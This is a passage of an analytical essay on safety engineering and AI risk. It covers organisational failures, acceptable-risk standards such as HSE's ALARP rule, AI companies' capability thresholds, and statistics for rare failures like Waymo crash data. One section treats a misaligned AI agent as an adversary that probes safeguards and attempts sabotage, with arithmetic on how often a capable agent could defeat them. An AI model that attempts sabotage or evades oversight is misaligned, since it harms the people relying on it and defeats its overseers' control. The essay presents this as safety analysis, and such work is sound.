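Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A company that evaluates an AI model in one setting and then uses it in another is relying on the same kind of evidence.

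A more direct example is an American health care model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of treatment as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients spent less than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure had introduced it.

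In other cases, somebody found the danger but the organisation failed to act. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed how vulnerable the bank was to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses caused by rising rates set off a run on the bank, and it collapsed. A better test would not have helped, because managers were unwilling to believe the result. Kroll and colleagues therefore argue that a safety evaluation is of little use if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

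Kroll and colleagues look for a partial solution in "site reliability engineering", the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance on how much failure they will accept, and delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. They can usually overrule the limit, but the process is designed to discourage this. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this discipline aims for "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid the defined losses altogether. Site reliability engineering also works best where a company loses money from its own failures, which may not happen when those failures harm strangers.

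The historical evidence has a selection problem because Kroll and colleagues looked at organisations that had disasters. They found haste, poor incentives and suppressed warnings, but they say these conditions are widespread in the technology industry. Measuring how much each one raises the risk would require a comparison with organisations that avoided disaster. Some of the cases are also debatable. They present Chernobyl as an accident without a specific component failure, but the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them, which many people would call a dangerous component. The health care model is enough to support the narrower claim that good components can make a bad system, which doesn't need a comparison group.

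### When the agent is the source of the danger

In both arguments, AI is mostly something that people and organisations use well or badly. Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, reply that a capable AI agent can itself be the hazard.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a version of this view for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They group risks largely by who, if anyone, intends harm. The adversary is the user in cases of misuse and the AI system in cases of misalignment, where the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias learned in training. Mistakes have no adversary, as when an agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They think standard safety engineering works well for mistakes.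 They also describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and would not disappear if any one of them behaved differently.

If misalignment does make an agent an adversary, safety becomes a security problem. The holes in Reason's slices no longer have to line up by chance, because the agent can look for a way through them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this with espionage. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

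An agent also carries its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has the opportunity, from one job to the next. A dishonest bookkeeper is a hazard to any firm that gives him access to its accounts. The setting still matters, since he can steal much less from a firm that requires two signatures on every cheque.

Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in one task out of a thousand, and outside safeguards stop 99% of the attempts. Sabotage then succeeds once in 100,000 tasks. If a more capable agent makes attempts just as often but defeats the safeguards half the time, it succeeds once in 2,000 tasks. Without better safeguards, the developer would have to make attempts fifty times rarer to get back to the original risk. Improving the safeguards may be the easier way to reduce the risk from a weak agent, but when an agent can get past almost any safeguard, nearly all the safety has to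 come from it not attempting sabotage.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered this concern in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the main defences against misalignment are also outside the model, and that organisations will give an agent important work only after it has done less important work well. That precaution wouldn't help against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to make deception easier to detect. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become so capable that human control will no longer be enough. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether safeguards will keep up with the agents.

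Each side concedes something to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not against alignment, which has reduced harmful outputs and made casual attacks harder. Kroll and colleagues don't dismiss technical work on models either, although they reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, which rules out much of what worries the alignment researchers. Among the alignment researchers, Shah and colleagues want monitoring and access controls that limit the damage even if training fails to produce an aligned model, and they call technical research only half of the picture. The AI Futures Project agrees that outside controls are important, especially early on, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and unagentic.

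Some people concerned with AI risk have come to accept at least part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In his reply to them, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, agrees with them outright and calls confusing alignment with safety a pervasive mistake.

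Alignment can increase some risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. An agent that faithfully does what people want is more useful to both doctors and terrorists. They think alignment can in principle avoid this side effect, and that good governance is essential in any case.

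### What the field of AI safety should include

What counts as AI safety research is a separate question from where to put the safeguards. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the "Safety Conception", on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify, as would research on agents that might try to seize power. They reject the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception", which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

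They ask which definition would best help to reduce harm and explain why the field's typical projects belong together. On the second point, they note that a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training data. Most technical research also uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. This is a good argument against a strict boundary between present and future harms. The broad definition still excludes some work, such as research on whether the power of AI companies is legitimate or on new forms of political representation.

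Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against the Engineering Conception depends on how much counts as engineering. They object that it would exclude proposals to license powerful models, but Leveson's approach could probably include such proposals, since it also analyzes regulators and managers. It is harder to see how her approach could include philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, so their objection is stronger there, at least if such work helps to reduce harm.

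Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that their definition would reduce harm is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects by expected contribution to harm reduction with communities that exclude some projects from the start. The first is bound to do better if it can estimate those contributions well. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that technical work is much easier to assess on existing systems. If funders therefore prefer quick, measurable results, they may neglect rare catastrophes even when work on them deserves the money, and a separate budget could then prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophic risks don't deserve priority, and reply that these risks would still get it if they did, but this assumes that funders would judge correctly.

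The definition also depends on what a project aims to do, not what it achieves. A training method meant to reduce harm counts as AI safety even if it backfires. That is reasonable for a field of research, since medical research includes treatments that turned out to hurt patients. But it means the label is no evidence that a project makes anyone safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a focus on future catastrophes lets companies talk about safety while resisting regulation. Under their definition, a company could do the same by filtering rude words out of its chatbot and calling that AI safety.

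## How much safety is enough

Once the hazards in a system are known, someone still has to decide how far to reduce them. A chemical plant can nearly always add another valve or hire another inspector, but at some point the money would do more good in a hospital. Attempts to decide how much safety is enough have drawn on accident records, surveys, the amounts people pay to avoid danger, and legal standards of what is reasonable.

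### What people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that accident records could show how much risk the public accepts. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had reached by trial and error an "essentially optimum" balance between risks and benefits. If so, the number of deaths and the size of the benefits already show what risks people accept, and nobody needs to ask them.

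Starr concluded that people will accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from imposed hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

These figures are less reliable than they appear. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. For imposed risks, there were only four data points, and the three that had benefit figures suggested a sixth power. The two curves cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method. They add that Starr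 gave proper warnings about his results, but that people who cited him often left those warnings out.

Better data would not remove the main objection, which is that people put up with many risks they would not choose. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. Society's habits may also be a poor guide. *Risk within reason* describes a society that gives too much weight to trace carcinogens and does too little about cars and diet, so a regulator who copied past behaviour would repeat these mistakes.

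### What people say they accept

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein preferred to ask people directly. With two colleagues, they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members thought most of the current risks were too high. They accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities, as Starr had claimed, but this and later surveys suggested that people cared not only whether a risk was voluntary, but also whether it was familiar, controllable and fair, and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

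The surveys help explain why experts and the public often disagree. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' ratings of risk closely follow the number of deaths in an average year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well if asked, but their ratings of risk also reflect other concerns, such as the threat to future generations. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, yet it greatly affected the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues think this was partly because people took the accident as a sign of worse to come.

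The main problem with asking people how much safety they want is that they don't have to make trade-offs. A respondent can call for safer cars on one page of a survey and cheaper cars on the next. Unsurprisingly, people want most things to be safer when nobody tells them how much it would cost. An average answer can also hide deep disagreements. Slovic and colleagues cite a study that sorted people into four groups, including one that focused on benefits and another that focused on risks. A compromise between these two groups might satisfy neither.

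### What a life is worth in money

Economists try to account for the cost of safety. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. It describes what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

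The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the official value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Under an ordinary cost-benefit rule, a regulator requires a safety measure only if its benefits, including the value of the deaths it prevents, exceed its cost. Regulators can also compare very different measures this way. If a crash barrier prevents a death for every $5 million spent and a new brake prevents one for every $50 million, buying barriers first will save more lives.

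The right value is disputed. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult figure for children. W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach, according to a comment quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). The figure also partly measures wealth, because richer people can pay more to avoid the same danger.

The main objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, which would be true even if everyone agreed on the dollar value of a life. Suppose a night watchman has a 1 in 500 chance each year of dying in an explosion. At $14.2 million per life, removing that risk is worth $28,400 a year. If removing it would cost $40,000 a year, he would be left where he is under the cost-benefit rule, however dangerous his job is compared with other people's.

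### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, an employer must justify leaving out a safety precaution. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may do so only if the money, time and trouble the precaution requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls this a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

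Employers usually do not need to calculate costs and benefits, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice. HSE looks at costs and benefits mainly when the hazard is large or the technology is new. Even then, an employer cannot use a calculation to justify poor engineering or a risk that is too high to tolerate.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as normally unacceptable for workers, whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed to a danger for the benefit of society as a whole. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these levels a risk is "tolerable", meaning that people will put up with it for its benefits if somebody assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

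HSE presents these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers. HSE has also acted on risks below the broadly acceptable level. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

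HSE proposes a separate limit for large accidents. An accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site would be intolerable if its estimated frequency were more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Part of the British rule therefore comes from what a government had already accepted, so it is open to some of the same objections as Starr's method.

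### One plant under both rules

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has an example that shows how the British rule differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year and will run for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE uses 2003 values, with £1,336,800 for each death, and multiplies each kind of harm by its value, the yearly chance and the number of years:

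- deaths: 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684
- permanent injuries: 40 × £207,200 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £2,072
- serious injuries: 100 × £20,500 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £512
- slight injuries: 200 × £300 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £15

Removing the risk is therefore worth £9,283. Under the ordinary rule, the company should spend no more than that. Under the British rule, it must also allow for gross disproportion. Because an explosion would be so serious, HSE multiplies the benefit by up to ten, so spending about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable. The ordinary rule would reject a £50,000 blast wall that removed the risk, but the British rule would probably require it. Both rules would require the wall if it cost £5,000 and reject it if it cost £500,000.

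The two rules also differ over the night watchman. His 1 in 500 risk is twice HSE's limit for workers, so except in unusual circumstances his employer would have to reduce it or close the post, even though reducing it would cost more than the benefit is worth.

The weakest part of the British rule is the factor of ten. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to three for workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. UKOPA (2025), which represents British pipeline operators, objects that the choice of factor is subjective and likely to cause disputes. It also complains that the sum in HSE's example would not pay for any significant risk reduction on most buildings, and that using a factor of ten for 20 deaths leaves it unclear what factor to use for a disaster on the scale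 of Bhopal.

The objection is fair, but HSE's factor at least makes the preference for safety visible, and the ordinary rule has a similar weakness. With the current American value of a life, the 20 deaths alone would come to $71,000 instead of £6,684. Inflation and the exchange rate explain some of the difference, but the choice of value can matter about as much as the choice of factor.

### The precautionary principle

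Both calculations need a probability, and for a new technology there may be no good estimate. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms forbid an activity until its supporters show it is safe.

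The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A new drug may poison people if a regulator approves it, but people who needed it may die if the regulator delays it, so a principle that forbids whatever might cause serious harm forbids both choices. He thinks people believe the principle gives an answer only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the others, including the new risks that a precaution can create. HSE puts the yearly risk of death from electricity, for example, at around one in a million, but points out that electricity saves many more lives by running things like life-support machines.

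One reply is to restrict when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits it to realistic dangers where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they could gain beyond the safest option's guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The principle then doesn't apply to the drug, because a dying patient cares very much about what the drug might achieve, and refusing it also has an unacceptable outcome. The regulator has to decide some other way. The restriction also excludes many of the cases people argue about.

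In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. If a mere possibility of harm is enough to ban a pesticide, then a mere possibility that the ban will cause a famine is enough to rule out the ban. The regulator must then require stronger evidence or find a precaution that the same standard doesn't rule out, such as keeping the pesticide away from rivers. Among consistent precautions, Steel prefers the less costly. I think this answers the objection that the principle contradicts itself, but people still have to judge how strong the evidence of each harm is.

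Hansson offers a more modest version of precaution, which concerns the standard of proof. Scientists rightly demand strong evidence before they add a claim to the textbooks, but it would be unreasonable for a government to ignore every early sign that a chemical is poisonous until the evidence reached that standard. He would let such evidence affect policy directly, as long as scientists assess its quality as carefully as they would for a textbook. On this view, precaution changes how much evidence a government needs before it acts, but doesn't specify what it should do. Sunstein's objection has little force here, since a government can apply the same standard to signs that the replacement chemical is poisonous.

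### Who bears the risk

The calculations so far mostly add up harms and benefits, regardless of who gets which. Hansson thinks this is a serious mistake. He imagines a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm but receive only a small share of the benefits. A favourable total does not by itself justify making them bear it for everyone else's benefit.

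Hansson's sharper example is a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after fixing the leak. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and ten if the manager releases the gas. Hansson says that a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair and would infringe his rights. Many people would probably think these reasons don't justify ten expected deaths, but even they would want to know whether the repairman had volunteered.

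The obvious remedy, a right not to have others impose risks on you, would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed. Making the right depend on consent does not help, because a resident could veto the driver's car and the driver could veto the smoke from the resident's coal fire. Hansson describes the result as a "society of stalemates". A defender of rights also can't easily exempt tiny risks. As the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, the tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no threshold for small harms, so it is hard to see what basis it would have for a threshold for small probabilities.

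Hansson's own solution, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), is to allow a risk to a person if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is an example, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. The factory's neighbours have a stronger complaint, which the factory might address by polluting less or giving them a share of the profits. HSE's limits reflect a similar idea, since they allow ten times as much risk for workers, who at least receive a wage, as for the public.

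This seems better than either adding everything up or giving everyone a veto, but a lot depends on what the "system" includes. If it includes the whole economy, the factory's owner can reply that the neighbours benefit from other people's factories. That reply is reasonable if the burdens even out, but not if the same town gets the factory, the rubbish dump and the motorway.

### Limits for artificial intelligence

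AI companies mostly set limits of another kind, based on what a model could do. Their safety frameworks define levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI has since rewritten its safety rules to add stronger monitoring and security, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

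Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, including one for novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Capability is easier to test than risk, but the same capability can carry different risks depending on who has access to it. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If ten million people can use it and one in a million would try, the expected number of attempts is ten. If only a thousand vetted researchers can use it and they are just as likely to try, the expected number is 0.001. The model has crossed the same capability threshold in both cases, but the expected number of attempts differs by a factor of 10,000. Capability thresholds also don't specify how small the remaining risk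 has to be once the safeguards are in place.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first state the highest probability it would accept for a given amount of harm, then work out which capabilities would exceed that limit without better safeguards. In day-to-day decisions it would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because current estimates of the risk are too unreliable. Having to state the limit would let outsiders object to it, though it wouldn't make the estimates any better.

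Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

HSE would be unlikely to let a chemical company run a dangerous plant just because a rival would otherwise build one. The argument is stronger for AI, because a rival's system could endanger the same people, so a pause by one company might reduce the total risk very little. But every company can reason this way, and together they may create a risk that none of them would have chosen. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and notes that the United States has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, although OpenAI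 and Anthropic temporarily slowed development in 2026 over safety concerns.

Some AI insiders estimate risks far above any limit HSE would accept. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year for every person alive, which is ten times HSE's limit for workers and a hundred times its limit for the public. HSE puts a person's ordinary risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1% a year, so by his estimate AI would double it. This is one researcher's judgement and isn't based on an accident record. But even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk would still be at the limit for the public.

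The rules that deal with missing probabilities and unfair burdens are also hard to apply to AI. Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies only if people care fairly little about the possible gains, but someone whose illness AI might help to cure would care a lot. Hansson's condition is that the people at risk benefit. Some of them will, but a farmer who never uses AI bears the same risk of extinction as the AI companies' shareholders.

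The expected harm also depends on how many people are exposed. A yearly risk of death of one in a million is broadly acceptable for one person at a plant, but if all eight billion people faced it, about 8,000 would be expected to die each year. Removing that risk would be worth about $114 billion a year at the American value of a statistical life, though people in poorer countries could not pay that much. Regulators who judge a worldwide risk by the individual limit alone will therefore allow far more harm than they may realise.

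Those 8,000 expected deaths could be 8,000 separate fatal accidents every year, or a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everybody dies at once. In the first case, people would notice the deaths and could improve the technology. In the second, there would probably be no deaths for thousands of years, and when the accident did happen, nobody would be left to learn from it. Hansson makes a related point about nuclear war, that society cannot rely on good and bad luck averaging out when one bad outcome is that large.

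HSE's limit for large accidents treats the second case much more strictly. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the rise in deaths, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for fifty deaths becomes 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths, far lower than any test could verify. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam, so this isn't a serious target for AI, but it shows that a limit designed for one factory is of little use for judging a risk to everyone.

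## Measuring safety when accidents are rare

A limit on risk is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. A restaurant can count how many cooks cut themselves each month, but the worst accidents are usually too rare to measure this way. A system that has never had such an accident may be very safe, or people may not have used it long enough to find out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a new lift has made *n* trips without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each trip, and one trip doesn't affect the next, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The larger *p* is, the more surprising the record becomes. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

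**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 1,000 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the lift's failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may well be much lower, since the bound only means that a record with no failures would have been surprising if the rate were any higher.

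The numerator rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. For 99% confidence when there have been no failures, it is 4.6 instead of 3.

The rule also assumes that future trips will be like past ones. If the lift carried one person at a time for all 1,000 trips, its owner can infer very little from the record about what will happen when twelve people get in.

### Driverless cars

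American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. The distance is three divided by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

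Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. A fleet that is twice as safe would have to drive twice as far to produce the same number of deaths. Injuries are easier to study because they are about seventy times as common. Fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

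Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. If so, the public would be part of the test before anyone knew accurately how safe the cars were.

That test is now well under way. By the end of June 2026, Google's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, one of them in August, after the period that the mileage covers. None appears to have been Waymo's fault. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver,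 police say not at fault*, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymos in two of the crashes. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo.

With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by that distance, or about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is twice the human rate, so these deaths alone can't show that Waymo's cars are safer. Excluding crashes that Waymo didn't cause lowers the bound to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate. But this comparison unfairly favors Waymo, because the human rate includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless.

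Counting every fatal crash, however, is unfair to Waymo. The San Francisco crash involved at least five other vehicles. In national statistics, the death would be counted against the miles driven by all vehicles, but here it is counted against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo tries to avoid this problem in its own comparisons by counting crashed vehicles in both groups. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

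The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The upper bound for three events is about 7.8, and even at that bound the reduction would be about 87%. In Los Angeles, the company had no such crashes in 67 million miles, compared with 11 expected for human drivers. By the rule of three, that record would be surprising if Waymo's true rate were more than three crashes over that distance, and a rate of three would still be 73% below the human figure.

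These are the company's own figures, but independent research supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 68% in crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% in crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction was 71% or more in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

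Waymo's cars seem to injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the streets where they operate. But they have mostly driven in mild weather, and the comparisons leave out freeways. The results also may not apply to other companies. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for any of them because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The cars have also changed as they accumulated those miles. This kind of calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini explains in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo combines data from many versions of its software because splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version. But an update can introduce a fault that was not present during the earlier miles.

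A good safety record on one kind of road may be weak evidence of safety on another, such as a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. A regulator that looked only at crashes would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though a car driving towards road workers endangers them whether or not it hits anyone.

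### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft designers face a more extreme version of the same problem. They commonly aim for no more than one failure that would destroy an airliner per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. Testing one computer for that long would take about 340,000 years, and testing a thousand at once would still take about 340 years.

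Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered possible ways around this. Engineers can remove faults as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but they would still have to test for impractically long to reach one in a billion. Alternatively, several teams can write separate programs for the same job and let the programs vote on each decision. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in ten billion hours.

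It is hard to show that two programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million test cases, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different people find the same parts of a problem hard. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and even one failure in a thousand affects both, the pair fails once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often for an airliner. To rule out such a small overlap, engineers would have to do about as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

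Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what people should expect from a program that has not yet failed. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then watches a program run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). So after a year without a failure, they should give the program only an even chance of getting through the next year without one.

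The outlook is better if there are other reasons to trust the program, such as a mathematical proof that it meets its specification or long experience with a nearly identical one. But then most of the confidence comes from those reasons, which somebody has to justify. A proof, for example, doesn't help if the specification is wrong. One practical response is to rely less on the software. If a simple mechanical backup can land the aircraft when the computer fails, the computer doesn't have to meet such an extreme target.

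### The Space Shuttle

When a record is too short to show how safe something is, people rely on calculation and judgement, and their estimates can differ enormously. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

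He also described a simpler estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 might be reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. This method ignores nearly everything that made the Shuttle different from other rockets, but its answer was much closer to the truth than the managers' estimate.

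The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two orbiters were lost, the second when *Columbia* broke up in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights. With only two losses, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At that risk per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about one in a million, compared with about 39% at a risk of 1 in 100.

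Before the *Challenger* disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 successful missions. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the risk of disaster was probably below about 1 in 8 per flight. It fitted the estimates of NASA's engineers and managers almost equally well, so it gave no reasonable basis for choosing between them.

The managers' error is common. Kroll and colleagues describe how analysts multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, then ignore the risk because the product is so low. Those probabilities often come from the manufacturers and hold only if somebody maintains the components properly. Multiplying many small probabilities can look more rigorous than Feynman's count of failed rockets, but leaving out one possibility, such as a seal that stiffens in the cold, can make the result irrelevant.

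### Injury rates and disasters

Companies often try to learn about rare disasters from more common accidents. The idea goes back at least to the American insurance analyst Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio were fixed, a company could prevent deaths by preventing minor injuries such as cut fingers, and measure its progress by counting them.

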